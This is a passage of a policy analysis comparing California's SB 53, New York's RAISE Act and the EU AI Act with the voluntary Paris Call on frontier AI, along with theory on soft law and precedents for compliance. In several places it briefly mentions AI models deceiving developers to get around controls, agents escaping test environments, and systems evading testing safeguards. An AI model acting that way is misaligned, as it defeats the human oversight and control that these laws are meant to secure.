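The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Its main duties fall on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. OpenAI and Anthropic almost certainly qualify, but smaller signatories such as Cohere probably don't.

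A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models.

Only the state's attorney general can sue over a violation, and the maximum penalty is $1 million. An earlier version set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. A million dollars is a small sum for a company that spends billions on computing, so bad publicity from a lawsuit might worry it more. The penalty clause covers only large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical incidents, but the clause sets no penalty if they don't.

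SB 53 defines incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A risk is "catastrophic" only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. So OpenAI probably had no duty to tell California about the Hugging Face break-in, unless its models had deceived the company to get around its controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

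There is little public evidence of how California has used the law. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records act, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish anonymised figures until 2027. The attorney general has to go to court to obtain a penalty, so a case would at least be visible.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, copies much of SB 53, including the thresholds. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the main differences, including a requirement that developers report critical incidents within 72 hours and a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. Lawmakers cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level before the law took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

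| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who enforces it | European Commission | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general and a new state office |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
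| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |

Congress could still override both state laws, but it appears not to have done so by early December. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes a White House executive order that seeks to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in broadband funding, though the order can't repeal a state law.

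A federal law might also be stricter. In September, senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). At that rate, the penalty for a violation could reach California's maximum penalty after four days.

### Which Paris promises are already law?

| Promise in the Paris Call | Where the law requires it | Main gap |
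|---|---|---|
| Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | EU, California, New York from 2027 | The public sees little of the EU documentation, and the states focus on catastrophic risks |
| Support independent evaluation | EU, in part | The AI Office can send in evaluators, but the Act doesn't make developers hire any |
| Have a way to shut models down, including in training and internal use | None of the three | The EU can order a recall, but only from the market |
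| Share information on serious incidents | EU, California, New York from 2027 | Unclear or narrow definitions, and no duty to warn rival developers |
| Publish evaluation findings in a standard format | None of the three | Developers in California publish summaries in their own format |
| Give whistleblowers a safe channel | EU, California | California's new protections cover only staff who work on the risk of critical incidents |

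The EU laws listed here apply to every signatory that offers a sufficiently capable model in the EU. The state laws apply mainly to OpenAI and Anthropic, and perhaps to Microsoft, depending on how much computing power it has used to train its own models.

All three laws require incident reports, but the Call does not. As recently as July 2025, only China and the EU required such reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

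A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to have a way to shut a model down completely before they started training it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The AI Act requires that people be able to stop a high-risk AI system, but the EU has postponed this rule, and it wouldn't apply to a model that is still in a developer's laboratory.

Signatories could close part of this gap themselves. SB 53 lets California penalise a large developer that doesn't follow its own safety framework, which has to cover risks from internal use. If OpenAI or Anthropic wrote a tested shutdown mechanism into its framework, the Paris promise would become enforceable in California. The company could later remove the mechanism, but would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

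Governments made the whistleblower promise. France, Finland and the Netherlands can cite a reporting tool that the AI Office has launched. California did not sign the Call, but its law may do more for staff at the companies that did. It bars developers from retaliating against employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The law does not cover contractors.

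Governments also recognised a need for laws on liability for large-scale damage. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. Gori told Soares that a manufacturer could argue that its product had left its control against the company's will. A developer whose model had escaped from a test would probably try that defence.

### Can anyone sue over a broken promise?

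Regulators and investors can sometimes sue a company over a voluntary public promise, but they would usually have to show that the company misled people. A company that openly drops a promise it made sincerely, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, probably hasn't misled anyone.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and it has often treated companies' privacy policies as promises. Facebook settled one such case in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the settlement. The FTC would have to prove that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and that it was material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or use, but not that the company intended to deceive. For the Paris Call, materiality would be the hardest part to prove, since few people choose a chatbot because its maker signed a declaration. It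 would be easier to prove for a business customer that asked about safety before signing a contract.

EU consumer law is more relevant. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, breaking a code of conduct can count as misleading consumers if the company advertises that it is bound by the code. The broken commitment has to be firm and verifiable, and the breach has to be likely to affect a consumer's decision. The promise to disclose known risks might qualify if a court accepted the Call as a code of conduct, but a commitment to "working on" better governance would not.

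Securities law protects investors and is relevant to Microsoft and to Anthropic, which went public in November 2026. Under the main American anti-fraud rule, shareholders must prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false or misleading statement, that they relied on it, and that they lost money because of it. The Securities and Exchange Commission doesn't have to prove reliance or loss.

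Courts often reject claims based on general promises of good conduct. In 2017 a federal appeals court in California rejected a suit against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken the company's published ethics code, because the court considered the code aspirational. A suit based on the Paris Call would face the same objection. If a company that signed later made a statement of fact, such as "we can shut down every model in our laboratories", that statement would be much easier to test in court.

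Investors who bought shares in Anthropic's initial public offering can sue more easily if its registration statement contained a material falsehood. They don't have to prove that the company knew the statement was false, and the usual protection for forward-looking statements doesn't apply to an initial offering. But any damages for a broken safety promise would go to shareholders, not to anyone the model harmed.

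For OpenAI and Anthropic, SB 53 is probably the simplest law to enforce. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. California's attorney general wouldn't have to show that any customer or investor relied on the statements. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances.

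### Beyond the EU and two states

The EU rules apply to Google and Meta, which did not sign the Paris Call, and to any Chinese developer that offers its models in the EU. They therefore cover more companies than penalties in the Call could have.

However, the Commission's strongest power is to control access to the EU market. A developer that withdraws a model from Europe can keep using it at home, and an escaped agent can attack a European company from a data centre in Texas. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, also warned in Soares's article that a provider could say it had shut down the offending model and was using a different one. A recall won't delete copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

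None of the three laws covers a developer that sells nothing in the EU and has no ties to California or New York. Most of the governments that signed are outside the EU, and Canada, for example, still has no binding rules on frontier models. These governments therefore depend largely on the EU, California and New York to regulate the companies.

Both laws also exempt some government uses. The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. SB 53 excludes the lawful activities of the US federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. A model built for offensive cyber operations, one of the uses that most worried the Paris signatories, could fall outside both laws if the customer were a government.

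## Why did governments choose a voluntary text, and can such texts work?

Governments could agree on a voluntary text quickly and get the companies to sign it, while binding rules had no prospect of American support. Such texts can work, mainly by leading to standards and reports that later laws adopt, but they rarely make anyone do something expensive. None of the leaders who signed the Paris Call seems to have explained publicly why it is voluntary, so the case for that choice has to be inferred from what they said about its purpose.

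### The case for a voluntary text

Macron came closest to explaining the choice in his post on 9 November, which Stanciuc reproduced. He wrote that safety would be "garantie par l'engagement de chacun" (guaranteed by everyone's commitment). On this view, safety depends on what each participant commits to doing, with no authority above them.

The best argument for a voluntary text is speed. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he also read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, warned that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control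 them". The EU proposed its AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. A treaty could easily take as long. The Paris signatories settled their text at one meeting, although officials must have worked on drafts beforehand.

However, a text that governments can sign quickly may still take a long time to have any effect. The Paris signatories set no dates, so they gave up much of the advantage of speed.

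The second argument for a voluntary text is that companies signed it too. Most of the leading laboratories are in countries that did not sign, so a treaty among the signatory governments could not have covered OpenAI's internal work in California, but OpenAI's own promise at least does. A shared text also gives a careful company some assurance that a few of its rivals have accepted the same terms. This partly addresses Anthropic's complaint that pausing alone lets others take the lead, although the assurance is weak without Google.

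Defenders can also present the Call as preparation for law. In the text the Government of the Netherlands published, the signatories record a consensus on the need for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework". They probably would not have written that if they thought voluntary promises were enough. A law that requires testing needs tests that give the same result whoever runs them, and the EU has already had to postpone some of its rules because technical standards were late.

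Britain makes this argument most openly. Burnham indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). But a government that waits for international agreement could delay its own laws indefinitely. In September a parliamentary committee on human rights asked for a comprehensive AI law. The government replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing regulators, and it has no timetable for an AI bill. International cooperation is thus already a reason for delaying legislation in Britain.

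Canada's government has published the declaration but said little to defend making it voluntary. The companies don't appear to have defended that choice in any detail either. Burnham told the committee that people in the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, had said that governments needed to intervene. His account and the executives' remarks in February suggest that the companies might have accepted more than a voluntary text.

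### The September call

Seven weeks earlier, some of the same governments had asked for more. On 21 September, the office of Finnish President Alexander Stubb published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which warned that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards. Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed it. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a call for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body.

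The 21 included Canada, Finland and the Netherlands, which later signed the Paris Call, and Germany, Spain, Australia and South Africa, which do not appear on the Paris lists. France, Britain, Japan, India, South Korea, the United States and China were missing. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* cautioned that a missing signature does not mean opposition, and the French minister for AI had not commented. Macron may have preferred to wait for his own meeting. In November the Paris signatories credited the September call with helping to lay the groundwork for theirs.

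The Paris text is worded more softly than the September one. The September signatories wanted safety tests before a model's release, while in Paris the developers promised to support outside testing "where appropriate". The September signatories also proposed examining an international oversight mechanism that would set common standards and help countries share information about incidents. The Paris signatories agreed only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" might help.

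The Paris Call is probably weaker than the September call because companies had to sign it. Governments can easily call for mandatory tests of someone else's product, and the September call is itself only an appeal. But the comparison weakens one defence of the Paris Call, that no group of governments would have signed anything stronger.

### The United States, China and the Security Council

The UN Security Council discussed AI on 23 September. It is the only UN body that can impose binding duties on every member state, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. A day later, Aguirre (2026) responded to leaders' remarks at the UN in *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute. He welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions.

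The White House still opposed global governance of AI a month later, according to EconoTimes' *UK Plans to Center AI in 2027 G20 Presidency* (2026). No change in wording could have overcome that objection, because it was to having international rules at all.

China's position is less clear. It signed the declaration of the February 2025 summit in Paris, which called for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported 58 signatories, not including the United States or Britain. China also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in 2025. It seems willing to sign international texts and join international bodies, at least when they impose few obligations on it or when it has helped to design them.

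### Why states choose soft law

In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal describe international agreements along three dimensions. Obligation is how far an agreement legally binds its members, precision is how exactly it defines the conduct it calls for, and delegation is how far it gives a third party authority to interpret and apply it. Hard law scores highly on all three, and an agreement becomes softer as any of them weakens.

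The Paris Call is weak on obligation and mostly weak on precision. It is slightly stronger on delegation because it includes a clause on strict compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise.

Abbott and Snidal argue that states often have good reasons to prefer soft law:

- It costs less to negotiate, and parliaments usually don't have to ratify it.
- States keep more of their sovereignty, which matters most in areas close to national security.
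- States can learn how a problem develops before they tie themselves to a solution.
- Governments with different interests, or with very different amounts of power, can compromise more easily.

All of this applies to frontier AI. Uncertainty is probably the strongest reason, because negotiators who had written detailed rules in 2023 would not have known about agents that break out of their test environments. Soft law can also lead to hard law later, though Abbott and Snidal think soft law is sometimes the better final form.

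Abbott and Snidal also expect hard law to be more attractive where cooperation would bring large benefits but members have much to gain by cheating, especially if others would struggle to notice. One example is a developer quietly skipping a safety test before a profitable release. The theory therefore explains why governments chose a soft text, but it also gives a reason to doubt that the text will work where the stakes are highest.

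### When everyone complies

A defender of the Call might point out that most states keep most of their international promises, even without penalties. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted this in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), but argued that states may choose agreements that require little more than what they would have done anyway. High compliance with such agreements shows only that they were undemanding.

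They measure an agreement by its depth, meaning how much it changes what members would otherwise have done. Deeper agreements bring larger gains but also make cheating more tempting, so they need stronger enforcement.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a safety framework costs a developer $1 million to write, outsiders will certainly notice if it is missing, and the bad publicity would cost $5 million. The developer will write the framework. But suppose a three-month pause costs $500 million, and outsiders have only a one in ten chance of noticing that the developer should have paused. The penalty for being caught would then have to exceed $5 billion to make pausing the less expensive choice, and bad publicity is unlikely to cost that much. The Seoul frameworks and the abandoned pledges to pause fit this pattern.

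Abram and Antonia Chayes were more optimistic in *On Compliance* (1993), arguing that states seldom break agreements deliberately. More often, they thought, the text is ambiguous or a government lacks the money or staff to carry it out, so they recommended help and transparency instead of punishment. A lack of money or staff could well explain why Sierra Leone might not comply, if it signed the Paris Call, but it is a much less plausible explanation for OpenAI or Microsoft. The Call's ambiguity is a problem, though, and clearer wording would remove some excuses without fines.

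A legally binding text can still require little of the states that join it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Each state that joins may decide how to apply the treaty to private companies and doesn't have to apply it to national security at all. Critics who ask only for a binding text could get one like this, which would do little about the dangers that most worried the Paris signatories.

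### More signatories or stronger promises?

Each demand added to a text tends to reduce the number of signatories, so negotiators have to weigh wider support against stronger commitments. The recent texts on AI do not fully fit this pattern.

| Text | Who joined | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| Paris summit declaration, February 2025 | 58 signatories, including China | Open, inclusive and ethical AI |
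| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | 21 countries and the European Commission | Mandatory testing, and a study of international oversight |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six to nine governments, and nine or ten companies | Disclosure, shutdown mechanisms, and outside testing "where appropriate" |

The drop from 58 signatories to 21 countries is what the theory predicts. But fewer governments signed the Paris Call than the September call, even though the Paris Call asks for less on testing. Its drafters got the companies' signatures, rather than more governments, in return for weaker commitments, and whether the Call succeeds should depend largely on what those companies do.

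Whether many signatories or strict commitments matter more depends on how the harm arises. Suppose ten developers would sign a weak text that leads each to add one week of testing, while only four would sign a strong text that requires eight more weeks from each. The strong text produces 32 extra weeks in total and the weak one ten. If risks add up across developers, the strong text is better. If the main danger comes from the least careful developer, one extra week from all ten might reduce the danger more, because the strong text does nothing about the six that stay out.

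Loss of control and the misuse of powerful models are closer to the second case, because one bad release could do enormous damage. Broad agreements should therefore work better, but only if the least careful developers join. Google, Meta and all Chinese developers are missing from the Paris Call, so it isn't broad, and it isn't deep either. It can still help with work that doesn't need everyone, such as developing tests, protecting whistleblowers and sharing warnings among signatories.

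In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom suggested that states could get around the trade-off by starting with a small group that wants deep cooperation and admitting others later, as their preferences move closer to the group's. A large founding group tends to agree only to what its reluctant members will accept. The argument supports CeSIA's advice to go ahead without the United States. It works less well for AI than for trade, because an outsider can build a dangerous model while it remains outside the group.

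### The 2018 cyberspace call

The closest precedent is Macron's 2018 cyberspace call, a set of nine principles that included protecting elections from interference, limiting the spread of malicious software and stopping companies from hacking back at their attackers. Companies could sign alongside states, and Microsoft was a prominent supporter. About 50 states joined at the start, and the total later reached about 80 states and 700 companies.

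The United States stayed out under Donald Trump and joined in November 2021 under Biden. A voluntary text can therefore stay open until a government that opposes it is replaced by one willing to join. The same could happen with the Paris Call, although AI changes a lot in three years.

There is much less evidence that the call made cyberspace safer. Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, the states that Western governments most often accuse of large attacks, never joined. In 2020 Russian intelligence carried out one of the largest espionage operations yet discovered, by tampering with software from the American company SolarWinds. The call also had no inspectors to check on the states that had signed.

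The 2018 call's main effect was probably on later diplomacy. In 2024 France and Britain started the Pall Mall Process on the commercial trade in hacking tools, and the following year a group of states agreed a code of practice. The subject was close to one of the call's nine principles, but several spyware scandals had also put it on the agenda in the meantime, so the two governments might have started the process without the call. The code's promises are more specific than the call's, but they are also voluntary and carry no penalties.

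### The Hiroshima process

The Hiroshima process did more to make promises checkable. The G7's October 2023 code of conduct lists 11 actions for developers, but at first nobody tracked what companies did about them. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework, a common set of questions on subjects such as how a company identifies risks, handles incidents and secures its models. By mid-2025 about 20 organisations had answered, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and their answers are public.

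This is good evidence that a vague text can later lead to some formal procedures, which in this case took about 15 months. Anyone can now compare two companies' answers to the same question. Wang and colleagues could not do this for the White House promises and had to piece together the record from scattered documents.

But companies write the answers themselves, and the OECD does not audit them. A company that does not report faces no penalty. The framework also doesn't show whether the code led companies to adopt the practices they report, so it can't settle the question that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom raised. Many of those practices probably existed before the code.

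The Paris signatories could easily use this framework by asking the OECD to add questions about the Call's promises, such as when a company last tested its shutdown mechanism and who watched the test. Three of the largest corporate signatories have already answered the existing questions. The new answers would still be unaudited, but specific enough for others to challenge.

### What a stronger agreement would need

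A stronger agreement would start with common risk thresholds. The EU and California already use thresholds based on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure. But computing power is a poor guide to danger because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less of it. Thresholds based on what a model can do would track danger more closely, but experts still dispute the tests they would require.

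Any fixed number would also go out of date. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, offers a partial solution. Its members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the new limits bind all members without further ratification. Governments may refuse to give other states that power over an industry they regard as vital to their security.

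Inspections would check whether developers respect the thresholds. Companies object that inspectors could leak trade secrets or help someone steal a model. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that the risk to trade secrets is manageable, because its inspectors visit commercial plants under rules that protect confidential information. Theft is a more serious problem, because a model's weights are much easier to copy than a factory. Inspectors could also miss some work on models. Large training runs require data centres that are hard to hide, but a developer can improve a finished model with far less equipment.

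Someone has to employ the inspectors, which is the argument for a standing body like the IAEA. The usual objection is that creating one takes too long. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953 and it came into being in July 1957, which was quick for a treaty organisation but would be very slow for AI. A body made up of the existing national institutes could start sooner, but it would have no power over a country that refused to cooperate, and it would compete with AI companies for the same few experts.

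Conditional market access would penalize both breaching the agreement and staying out of it. Members would allow a frontier model on their markets only if its developer, wherever it was based, met the common rules. The Montreal Protocol similarly restricted trade in controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join. The EU already controls access to its market through the AI Act, so a group of countries could extend that approach.

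This is probably the most practical of the four measures because it doesn't require American or Chinese consent, but it is also the most likely to provoke retaliation. The United States might respond with tariffs. Members that blocked the best models would also put their own businesses and cyber defences at a disadvantage, so a small country would hesitate to do it alone. Even a large group would have the same difficulty as the EU with models that developers use only in their own laboratories.

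More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have gone further and called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. A moratorium would need all four measures, and the temptation to cheat would be greater than under any other agreement.

### From Paris to the G20

Britain is leading the most concrete effort since the Paris meeting, although that effort did not come out of the Call. B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) reports that Burnham had already told the UN General Assembly in September that AI would be at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, which brings together 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. On 9 November he repeated the plan to Macron and the other participants.

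He gave details at the committee hearing on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out a proposed "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- people keep control of AI systems and can step in when something goes wrong
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
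- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors

The third guardrail is firmer than the Paris promise on testing, at least for now, because it lacks the qualifier "where appropriate". Burnham told the committee that the experts might even be "embedded within the AI labs". Liam Byrne, the MP questioning him, raised a problem with outside checks that rely on a company's cooperation. He said Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

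Britain hopes for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, according to Business Quarter, though Burnham accepted that governments might have to act sooner. The Paris Call has no comparable deadline. The plan would also bring in the United States and China, the two most important absentees from the Paris Call, because both are G20 members. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could block an agreement, and G20 declarations are also not binding.

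Politico's analysis of the plan, summarised in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, disagreements inside the British government and a tight timetable among the obstacles. It compares Burnham's hopes with what Gordon Brown achieved as host of the G20 in 2009, when governments strengthened financial regulation after the banking crisis.

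The comparison is useful because the international rules on bank capital that followed the crisis are also soft law. A committee of central banks and supervisors writes them, and each country decides whether to make them law. The committee then publishes grades for compliance. In 2014 it judged the EU's version "materially non-compliant", but the EU paid no fine. Even so, banks in most large economies now hold more capital than before the crisis, because national supervisors can enforce the rules once they are law. Those supervisors already existed in 2009, whereas most G20 countries still have no regulator with similar powers over frontier AI.

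The first test will come when the AI Security Institute publishes its proposals for international standards, which it is to do before the G20 meets in Miami later in December, when the United States hands over the presidency. The developers that signed the Paris Call have promised to comply strictly with those standards if national authorities recognise them.
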